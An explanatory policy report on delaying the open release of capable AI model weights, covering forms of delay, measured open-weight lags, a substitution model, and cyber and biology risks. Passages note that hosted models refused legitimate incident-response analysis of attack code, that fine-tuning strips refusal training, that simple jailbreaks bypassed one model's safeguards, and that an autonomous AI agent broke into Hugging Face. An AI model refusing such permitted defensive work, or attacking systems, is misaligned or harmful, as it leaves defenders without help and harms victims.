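# Waiting periods before the open release of highly capable AI models

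## Open release and the ways to delay it

A waiting period is a deliberate delay between when an AI model is ready, or is already running as a hosted service, and when its developer publishes its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, trillions of them in the largest models, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. Proposals for waiting periods cover the most capable models, those that might help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

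Open release means putting the weights where anyone can download them. This falls short of open source, a term that Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing parts matter little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model. The alternative is closed deployment, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model through a website or an API, the interface by which other software sends it requests. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way.

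### What a developer gives up on publication

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes how a developer permanently loses the ability to recall a model by publishing its weights. A company can switch off a hosted model or replace it with a corrected version, but deleting published weights doesn't remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

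After an open release, the developer also can't see what people do with the model. Every request to a hosted service passes through the developer's machines, where automatic filters can flag it and staff can ban the account. A downloaded copy runs on private hardware and sends nothing back to the developer. Licence terms are a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade it.

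Developers build safeguards into models by training them to refuse harmful requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of new examples, can do this at "minimal cost and effort", as Özcan and colleagues put it, and can also weaken safeguards by accident. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models.

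Safeguards built into an open model still have some value. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model of release decisions in which sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but the safeguards partly deter opportunists, who would not go to that trouble. Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed, though they seem harder to get past. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple bypass techniques on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, but whoever runs the test, the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness after someone finds it.

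A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. A waiting period therefore preserves the developer's choice. It also delays the benefits of open weights, which allow private hosting, cheap adaptation and some kinds of safety research that a hosted service does not.

### Four forms of delay

Proposals differ mainly in what brings the wait to an end.

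Under a fixed waiting period, the developer or a rule sets a number of days, and the model is released when they run out, regardless of what anyone has learned in the meantime. Outsiders can check compliance from the dates alone, but the number of days may have nothing to do with how long the protective work takes. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual precedent for using delay as a policy tool.

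A developer can instead begin with closed deployment, watch how people use and abuse the hosted model, and release the weights once it is satisfied. A stricter variant is the defender-first window, in which only selected defenders have the model before the public does. Anthropic did the first half of this in April 2026, but had no public release of the weights scheduled to follow. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave trusted security teams Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack) without human help. Fasano and colleagues report that the teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The window closed within about five months, when another company's model, GLM-5.3, made strong exploit-building ability available to anyone who wanted it.

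In pre-release review, someone outside the developer either tests the model or decides whether to approve its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of testing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it on 23 July. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, according to Willison (2026). Such an assessment gives people advance notice of a model's capabilities, while an approval regime would hold back the weights until the reviewer agreed to their release.

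Under conditional withholding, a developer promises to keep the weights back while stated risk conditions hold, for instance if tests show that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The promise may include no release date. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on credible evidence that someone can mitigate the risks, which comes close to making withholding the default for dangerous models. Other versions are based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing alternatives already allow, so a rival's release can lift the condition. Much depends on who decides that the condition no longer holds, because a strict judge could block release permanently or a developer judging itself could approve it with little scrutiny.

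In practice, developers combine these forms of delay. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but put off publishing the weights while it completed safety work. Z.ai thus began with closed deployment and made open release depend on a condition that it would judge itself.

### Chosen delay, natural lag and the four dates to record

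Open-weight models trail the best closed ones even when no one delays a release, because their developers take longer to reach the same level. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. It gives defenders some warning without any policy. A waiting period is time that someone chooses to add to this lag. A regulator who confuses the two might credit a waiting period with protection that came from slower development, or rely on a lag that no one has promised to maintain.

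Distinguishing the ways to delay open release requires four dates for each model. The first is the announcement, when the world, including rivals, learns that the capability exists. The second is the start of hosted access, when customers can use the model under the developer's supervision. The third is the publication of the weights, when the developer loses that control. The fourth is effective use, when a particular group can do the task in question with the model, and this date needs a separate entry for each relevant group.

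Moonshot announced another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026 and offered it in its apps and API straight away (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), then released the weights on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same general score 64 days before the weights came out. Moonshot chose to wait for 11 of those days, between the announcement and the release of the weights. The other 53 had passed before the announcement. This split is rough, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before it released the weights, and some of the 53 days may have gone into that work.

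Launch publicity tends to blur the difference between a model's announcement date and the date its weights are released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model as "open-weight" before anyone could download it. Maier observed that, until the weights appeared, the label described "an intention" and no outsider could check the company's benchmark numbers.

Effective use is the hardest of the four to determine. Commey writes it as min(*T*, *ℓ*), the shorter of two times counted from the day of publication. *T* is the time a group would need to get a comparable capability by some other route, and *ℓ* is the time it needs to put the published model to work. For a very large model, *ℓ* can be long. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than any home graphics card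 can hold. A hobbyist who will only run models at home must wait for a smaller one of equal ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run at home match frontier performance within a year or less. Someone willing to rent has a much shorter wait, because any hosting company can serve published weights.

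### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first closed model that scored as high as a given open-weight model, then counting the time between the two releases. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, both did this for hacking ability. Raschka used a general index, and Mozilla used the length of task that a model can complete.

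| Measured by | Open-weight models | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General capability index | 4 months on average |
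| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability index | 93 days |

AISI summarizes its results as four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from tasks that range from what a technically minded novice could do to what takes a specialist ten years to learn, with five attempts at each. The upper figure comes from "cyber ranges", mock networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI puts less weight on the ranges because there are fewer of them and because a model that stalls halfway may have the hacking skill but be unable to sustain a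 long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders.

A model can be close behind in one field and well behind in another, which explains much of the spread in lag estimates. NIST reports that CAISI placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model on cyber, so its lag was shorter in cyber. Kimi K3, by contrast, was further behind in cyber. It was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general index, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in the joint British and American cyber assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. A general lag can't be converted into a lag in dangerous capabilities, and none of the cyber figures measure capability in biology.

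The measured lag also depends on the date the counting stops. Raschka's 93 days runs from when Kimi K3.1 Pro's score level was first reached to 3 December, but only 64 of those days had passed when the model's weights came out. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. It also varies by country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

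The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. When a capability first appears in a restricted model, as with Mythos Preview, counting from the first public model understates the lag.

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring the gap between open and closed models as both improve. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, judged Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 on the four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art at the time. Current open and closed models both do so well on such benchmarks that these would show almost no gap between them. For this reason, Raschka chose an index that keeps the same scale over time. Barry's index is biased in a different way, because Epoch AI built it from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well a model constructs exploits,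 which is only part of an attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably understates their capabilities slightly and overstates the lag.

Open models can also become more dangerous while their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a December update, concludes that the cyber gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as a closed model from June. The lag is about the same as it was in July, but the open models now available are considerably more powerful.

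### Why the lag is not an attacker's wait

The lag in "six months behind" is the time between two release dates. An attacker's wait runs from the day a capability first exists until the day that attacker can use it, so the wait may not be six months.

Some attackers wait less because they may steal weights, buy hosted access through an intermediary, or distil a hosted model by training a copy on its answers. Anyone who gets past a hosted model's safeguards does not have to wait for an open release. Others wait longer because they lack hardware, skill or other tools an attack requires. Commey adds that a substitute need only be good enough for the task. A model that can find flaws may not be good enough to run an intrusion from start to finish, so two attackers with different aims can face different waits for the same release.

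The lag can also be measured only in retrospect. In July, AISI could say how far behind open-weight models were, but it warned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Defenders planning in April needed that prediction.

Commey's model replaces the single lag with a separate random waiting time for each group, with a known average. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders, scattered across many organisations, take 1.43 years. Both averages are assumptions chosen to explore the model, and both are longer than any lag in the table. Anyone setting a real delay would have to make new estimates. The measured lag helps estimate when a rival's open-weight model will arrive, but not how soon each group could get a substitute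 through theft, distillation or resold access.

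## Judging whether a delay would protect anyone

Withholding a model's weights does little to hinder an attacker who can steal a comparable model or rent one through an intermediary, but it may considerably hinder a hospital's security team that would do neither. A delay can therefore protect people, make no difference, or leave them worse off, depending on whom it slows down and what defenders accomplish before it ends.

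### The adaptation buffer

The usual argument for delay is that it allows time to prepare. In her spring 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls that time an "adaptation buffer".

Building the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper once someone has reached it. Toner reckons that a task needing a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming laptop a couple of years later. In AISI's hacking tests, prices fell faster than that. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

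A government that wanted to keep a particular AI capability from everyone would have to monitor more people and smaller machines each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land. Trying to withhold the capability permanently would be invasive and would still fail. A delay can only provide a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do, but the attackers can't do it yet.

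The buffer is the time between when someone can clearly forecast a capability and when that capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by holding back open releases, which Toner supports for a limited time. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the danger sooner, which doesn't require anyone to withhold anything. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun in 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

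Much of the preparation on Toner's list doesn't require access to the model. For cybersecurity, it includes helping critical infrastructure operators rework their defences and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to scale up vaccines quickly. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as sketches. But if nobody does this work, a delay only postpones the harm.

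Even if defenders can always use a newer model than attackers have, it takes time to build that model into security products and get people to install them. Some people object that having the newer model makes a buffer unnecessary, and Toner thinks this is true in some cases. The buffer may also be too short for the work, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving defenders no warning. Toner applies the buffer argument only to people misusing AI and is far less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

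The idea that a delay gives defenders time to prepare has caught on. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as "a defender's window". Someone designing a delay still needs to know who needs the time and how much is enough for them.

### Whom a delay holds up

Commey turns the question of whether a delay would protect anyone into a calculation. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and can choose among four policies: closed deployment, a defender-first window that ends in open release, immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards (safeguarded open release), or immediate publication with few or no safeguards (minimally restricted open release).

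A delay would affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, can pursue a substitute if the developer withholds the model. Most opportunistic attackers can't, and their numbers grow as access gets easier. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organizations, many of which are short of money and can't pursue a substitute in the ways sophisticated attackers can.

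Each group that looks for a substitute has a substitution rate, the rate at which substitutes become available to it. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. Theft, distillation, resold access and rival releases each have their own rate, and these rates add up, so a group with several routes waits less on average than it would with only one. After *t* years, the chance that a group with rate *s* still has no substitute is e^(−*st*).

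A rival's model may be an adequate substitute for only some tasks. According to a column in the national-security publication Lawfare, an independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### When restriction favours attackers

Commey measures a group's access as the total future time for which it has the capability, with later years counting for less. Suppose a group gets a substitute after *T* years and the discount rate is *r*. Its discounted access is then e^(−*rT*)/*r*. Averaging over all the possible waiting times gives

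*s* / (*r*(*s* + *r*))

for sophisticated attackers with substitution rate *s*. Defenders get the same expression with their own rate, *d*, in place of *s*. The expression always rises with the rate. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when *s* is greater than *d*.

With Commey's assumed rates (*s* = 0.95, *d* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.35), attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, which gives attackers an advantage of a little over two months. A group that had the model from the first day would get 2.86.

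Immediate open release would erase that advantage, since everyone would have the model from the start. But that doesn't mean the developer should publish, because release also gives the model to people who would otherwise have gone without. Commey measures this effect at a chosen future date by multiplying the model's usefulness to a group by the chance that the group would still have lacked a substitute. One year out, with the same assumed rates and a model equally useful to each group, release adds 0.39 units of capability for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. It adds nearly the full 1 unit for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability.

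So opportunists gain the most from release, followed by defenders and then sophisticated attackers. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much protection or harm each group produces with what it gains, and on the disadvantage of never being able to recall the weights.

Release can also add more capability for attackers than for defenders if the model is better suited to attack. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds slightly more to their capability (0.68, against 0.61 for defenders). In another, defenders find substitutes faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

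Commey proves that, in a simplified version of the model, the better choice changes at most once as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. If it does change, closed deployment is better below a threshold rate and open release is better above it. Closed deployment is better at every rate if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, and open release is better at every rate if the wider benefits of openness are large enough.

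Withholding a model does not weaken a hostile state that already has an adequate one, and it may deprive defenders of a tool they could use. It can still be the right choice, but only if the opportunistic misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh the loss to defence.

Defenders sometimes lack a tool that attackers have. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commey recounts that the response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more generally that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate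 AI Power* calls the current restrictions on access excessive and probably counterproductive for security. One incident can't show how often hosted models block legitimate work. The team also needed only a capable model that it could run itself, not the newest weights.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives the selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they have working protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey derives the chance of this from the defenders' deployment rate *m*, the attackers' substitution rate *s*, and the length of the window *t* in years.

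Take a short moment d*u* at time *u* during the window. The chance that defenders finish in that moment is *m*e^(−*mu*) d*u*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−*su*). Assuming that the two are independent, multiply them and add up the results for every moment from the start of the window to its end:

∫₀ᵗ *m*e^(−*mu*) e^(−*su*) d*u* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

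The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's baseline, *m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers about thirteen. In a harsher example, *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers three months.

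| Length of window | Chance of success, *m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95 | Chance of success, *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 90 days | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Six months | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| No end date | 0.72 | 0.11 |

In the harsher example, a full year gives defenders roughly a one-in-nine chance of success, and waiting forever would barely improve it. Even in the baseline, nearly all the benefit comes in the first year. Speeding up defenders helps more than lengthening the window. With the baseline's six-month window, the chance of success is 0.60. Doubling the window raises it to 0.70, while doubling the deployment rate instead raises it to 0.80.

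In May 2026, a column in Lawfare questioned whether restricting Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 to a government-approved circle for 90 days would achieve much. The formula gives that plan a 42% chance in the baseline and 7% in the harsher example, so the doubt is reasonable, but its strength depends heavily on which rates are closer to the truth. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, warns that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws while repairs lag behind. Applying the formula requires knowing how fast those repairs are made.

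The formula treats protection as all or nothing. In practice, defenders secure one system at a time, so a window that "fails" may still protect many people. However, Commey also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders and fixes that don't work, both of which would lower the chance of success.

The assumption that attackers find substitutes at a constant rate is also questionable. It makes an attacker as likely to find one on the first day as on any later day, but if the main route is a rival's open release, everyone gets the substitute on the same day. If that release comes exactly five months into the delay, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to follow Mythos Preview, defenders working at the baseline rate have a 65% chance of finishing first. If attackers instead find substitutes at a constant rate, taking five months on average, the defenders' chance is 51%, even if the delay has no end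 date. Forecasting when a particular rival will publish may therefore be more useful than estimating an average.

### Comparing the four policies

Commey ranks the policies by adding up each one's benefits to society, then subtracting the expected harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The ranking depends on the inputs, so Commey compares the policies under 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them.

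| Policy | Share of combinations in which it ranks first | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open release | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | Higher misuse, with broad defensive access still valuable |
| Closed deployment | 18.3% | Severe misuse and slow attacker substitution |
| Minimally restricted open release | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

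Commey assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, so these shares are not probabilities. Widening the input ranges raises closed deployment's share from 18.3% to 32.3%, nearly level with safeguarded release at 33.4%, while narrowing them lowers it to 7.7%. The defender-first window ranks first in 642 combinations, but 118 of those are close to ties.

Commey also fixed the order of the benefits in advance, with closed deployment providing the least and minimally restricted release the most. Closed deployment ranks first in 31.5% of combinations when the assumed advantage of openness is small, and in 6.5% when it is large. Safeguarded release ranks first overall, but that is weak evidence in its favor for a reader who doubts that openness brings large benefits.

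The trends within the results are more useful than the totals. As sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, closed deployment's share falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range to 12.9% in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse increases. In this model, the number of less capable people who would have no other way to get the ability is a stronger reason to withhold weights than the threat from hostile states, which arguments about delay tend to focus on.

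A reviewer applying the model to a real release would need at least rough estimates of six things that Commey lists as unmeasured. Three of them are how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to get one legally and at what cost, and how long it takes to turn access into working protection. The other three are how much harm would come from attackers whom only an open release enables, how much extra defence wider access would produce, and how often hosted services block legitimate security work.

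### The dispute over cybersecurity

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) says he thinks defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. He notes that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they ship it because they control it. Defenders also have more room to improve, since a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organization it chooses by traditional means, so AI adds less to what that team can achieve. AI that is good at deceiving people has also been widely available for a few years without transforming crime.

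All this is a good argument for giving defenders the best hosted models, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Saxe's earlier essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, helps explain why. It argued that attackers had been wary of hosted models because providers log their activity, and investigators could use those logs to expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. If Saxe is right, closed deployment was deterring some attackers, and withholding weights did protect people until a good enough open model appeared.

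Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability to use unobserved, but argues for publishing them anyway because companies in democracies will otherwise let Chinese-controlled models run commands on their servers. States could also benefit from published weights. A ChinaTalk interview with Saxe covers how they could further train models such as GLM and Kimi to make cyber weapons. An open release may help a state with the skill to do that, even if it already has its own model.

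The evidence on opportunistic attackers is thin. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who found hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Those discussions show interest, but they don't show that the model has caused damage. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase by September in attacks on zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. Opportunists already succeed with flaws that are years old, so delaying a model that is only good at finding new ones would do little to stop them. But Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack, so a delay would matter more for a model with that ability.

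Developers of open models point to what defenders have done with them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as part of an "open shield" and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. The count comes from the company, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, three well-known figures in the security industry, had already warned in March that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. They expected attackers to benefit for the next two years. Saxe may still be right in the long run, but a delay of a few months would fall within that two-year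 period.

Events in the autumn came closest to testing whether a delay would protect anyone. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. A run of severe vulnerabilities and security incidents followed, which some security experts called "Black October". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, attribute it to AI that finds flaws and helps hackers exploit them.

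In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely but nervously stands by the earlier claim, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert still stresses that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would also have to put such a page somewhere that victims would visit.

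Lambert's comparison is flawed, though, because the defenders in Project Glasswing had been finding vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview for months before GLM-5.3 arrived. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release might mean that people had exaggerated the danger, or that the head start had worked. If the same weights had been released in April, attackers could have used them on software that nobody had yet checked with a model that strong. Black October is also ambiguous, because one would expect a wave of disclosures if defenders were finding flaws before criminals used them.

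This uncertainty is a stronger reason for delay if people could not recover from a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts criminal hacking among the risks that society can respond to after they appear, because once some companies had lost billions of dollars, others would spend more on security. On that view, publishing a hacking-capable model too early does serious harm, but not the kind that justifies waiting indefinitely.

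### Why biology may favour attackers

A pandemic would leave much less room to learn from a mistake. In July 2026 a group of technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

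The main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even if the effort went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing and then be given to people one at a time.

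Commey's formula shows how much this difference matters. If a biological defence takes three years on average and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate, a one-year window has a 19% chance of success and a window with no end date has a 26% chance. On these assumptions, giving vaccine developers a few months of early access to a model would rarely be enough. The three-year figure is only an illustration. Amodei, who runs a company that sells closed models, describes the asymmetry as a worry and wants testing before release to settle the question.

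If the worry is correct, it supports withholding a dangerous model for years, or indefinitely, rather than for a short window. Such a delay would work mainly by keeping the ability from people who couldn't get it any other way, even a few of whom could do enormous harm. It would stop working once an equally capable open model existed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. A model that answers such questions may still not give serious help with a weapon, so a developer that plans to withhold a model because of biological risks should first test what public models can already do.

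The case against a short delay is also weaker for defences that don't depend on vaccines. A supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse to sell to someone trying to make a pathogen, whichever AI model the customer used. Toner lists such screening among the measures to expand during the buffer. If governments could extend it within a year to the suppliers that don't yet do it, a one-year delay might be long enough for that defence, though far too short for a vaccine.

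## What waiting costs and who pays for it

Most people can use a powerful model through a hosted service, so they lose little when its developer holds back the weights. People who can't use or rely on a hosted service lose more. For as long as the wait lasts, they go without whatever the withheld model does better than the best open model they already have.

### Researchers

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls closed models "generally unsuitable" for evaluating models, comparing them, or explaining their behaviour from their internal workings. Once a provider changes or withdraws a hosted model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

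*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much research relies on closed models that can be retired, using 74,029 papers on language technology. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, a third of the papers that relied on these companies' models had used at least one version that no longer ran, and 1,348 papers had used only versions that no longer ran.

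Researchers lose the ability to rerun earlier work mainly when a developer never publishes a model's weights. They could still rerun it if the developer published the weights a year late, or on the day it retired the hosted version. Delay does more harm to research on how the newest models behave, because the findings are most useful while people are still deciding how to use those models.

Few researchers work with the largest open models. The median model in the audit had 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 350 times larger. A waiting period for only the most capable models would not affect most of this research, unless developers also held back the small models they make from large ones. Commey notes that DeepSeek published six smaller versions alongside its R1 model in January 2025.

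In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 papers using a single model family used an open-weight one, and that about 60% of those used a Chinese model. A waiting period that bound only American developers would therefore not cover most of the open-weight models these researchers use.

### Organisations that must keep their data

Some hospitals, banks and ministries can't send their records to an outside company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the legitimate professional uses of open models include sensitive data analysis and regulated work. Good open models already exist for some of this work. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on cancer-treatment decisions, and two of the three that offered the best performance for their cost were open-weight.

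Customers who rely on a hosted model also don't control whether it stays available. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check everyone's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back on 1 July. A firm running a capable model on its own machines could have kept working during those 19 days, though an older open model might have been enough.

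A lack of hardware, rather than the publication date, may be what holds up smaller organisations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3. A small hospital without them would have to pay someone else to host the model, and would again face the problem of sending data outside.

### Defenders outside the early-access list

How much a defender-first window hurts the defenders it excludes depends on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on detecting threats. GLM-5.3-flash, an open-weight model that cost $2 a run, scored highest. Under a tighter limit on the length of each run, Kimi K3 scored higher than the best closed model, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. A small security team doing this kind of work would lose little by waiting for the next model.

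The loss is larger in finding and exploiting flaws, where Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the top American models. Selected defenders can fix widely shared software for everyone, but they won't check the in-house code of a regional water company. Commey points out that scattered maintainers often know things about their own systems that a central team can't reproduce.

### Competitors of closed providers and their customers

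Open models put pressure on prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites mid-2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by), while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Moving work to open models would have been worth an estimated $25 billion a year. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic.

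The $25 billion estimate covers a shift to open models that were already public, and a ninety-day delay for a few new ones would cost some unknown fraction of that. Customers with demanding work also care less about price. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10% price cut came with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and that closed models kept much of the high-value work.

Companies that adapt or host open models to compete at the top of the market stand to lose the most. During the wait, providers of closed models face no cheap rival built on the withheld model. Özcan and colleagues caution that few studies directly examine the economic effects of open-weight models, so people often infer the benefits from older research on open-source software.

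### The case against a permanent gap

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the strongest case against keeping open models behind the frontier. OpenAI had just released an open model weaker than its own GPT-5, and Meta had postponed the release of its largest one. The commentator saw a consensus forming that open models should always trail closed ones, and warned of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent an essential technology from a few companies and can't inspect or adapt it.

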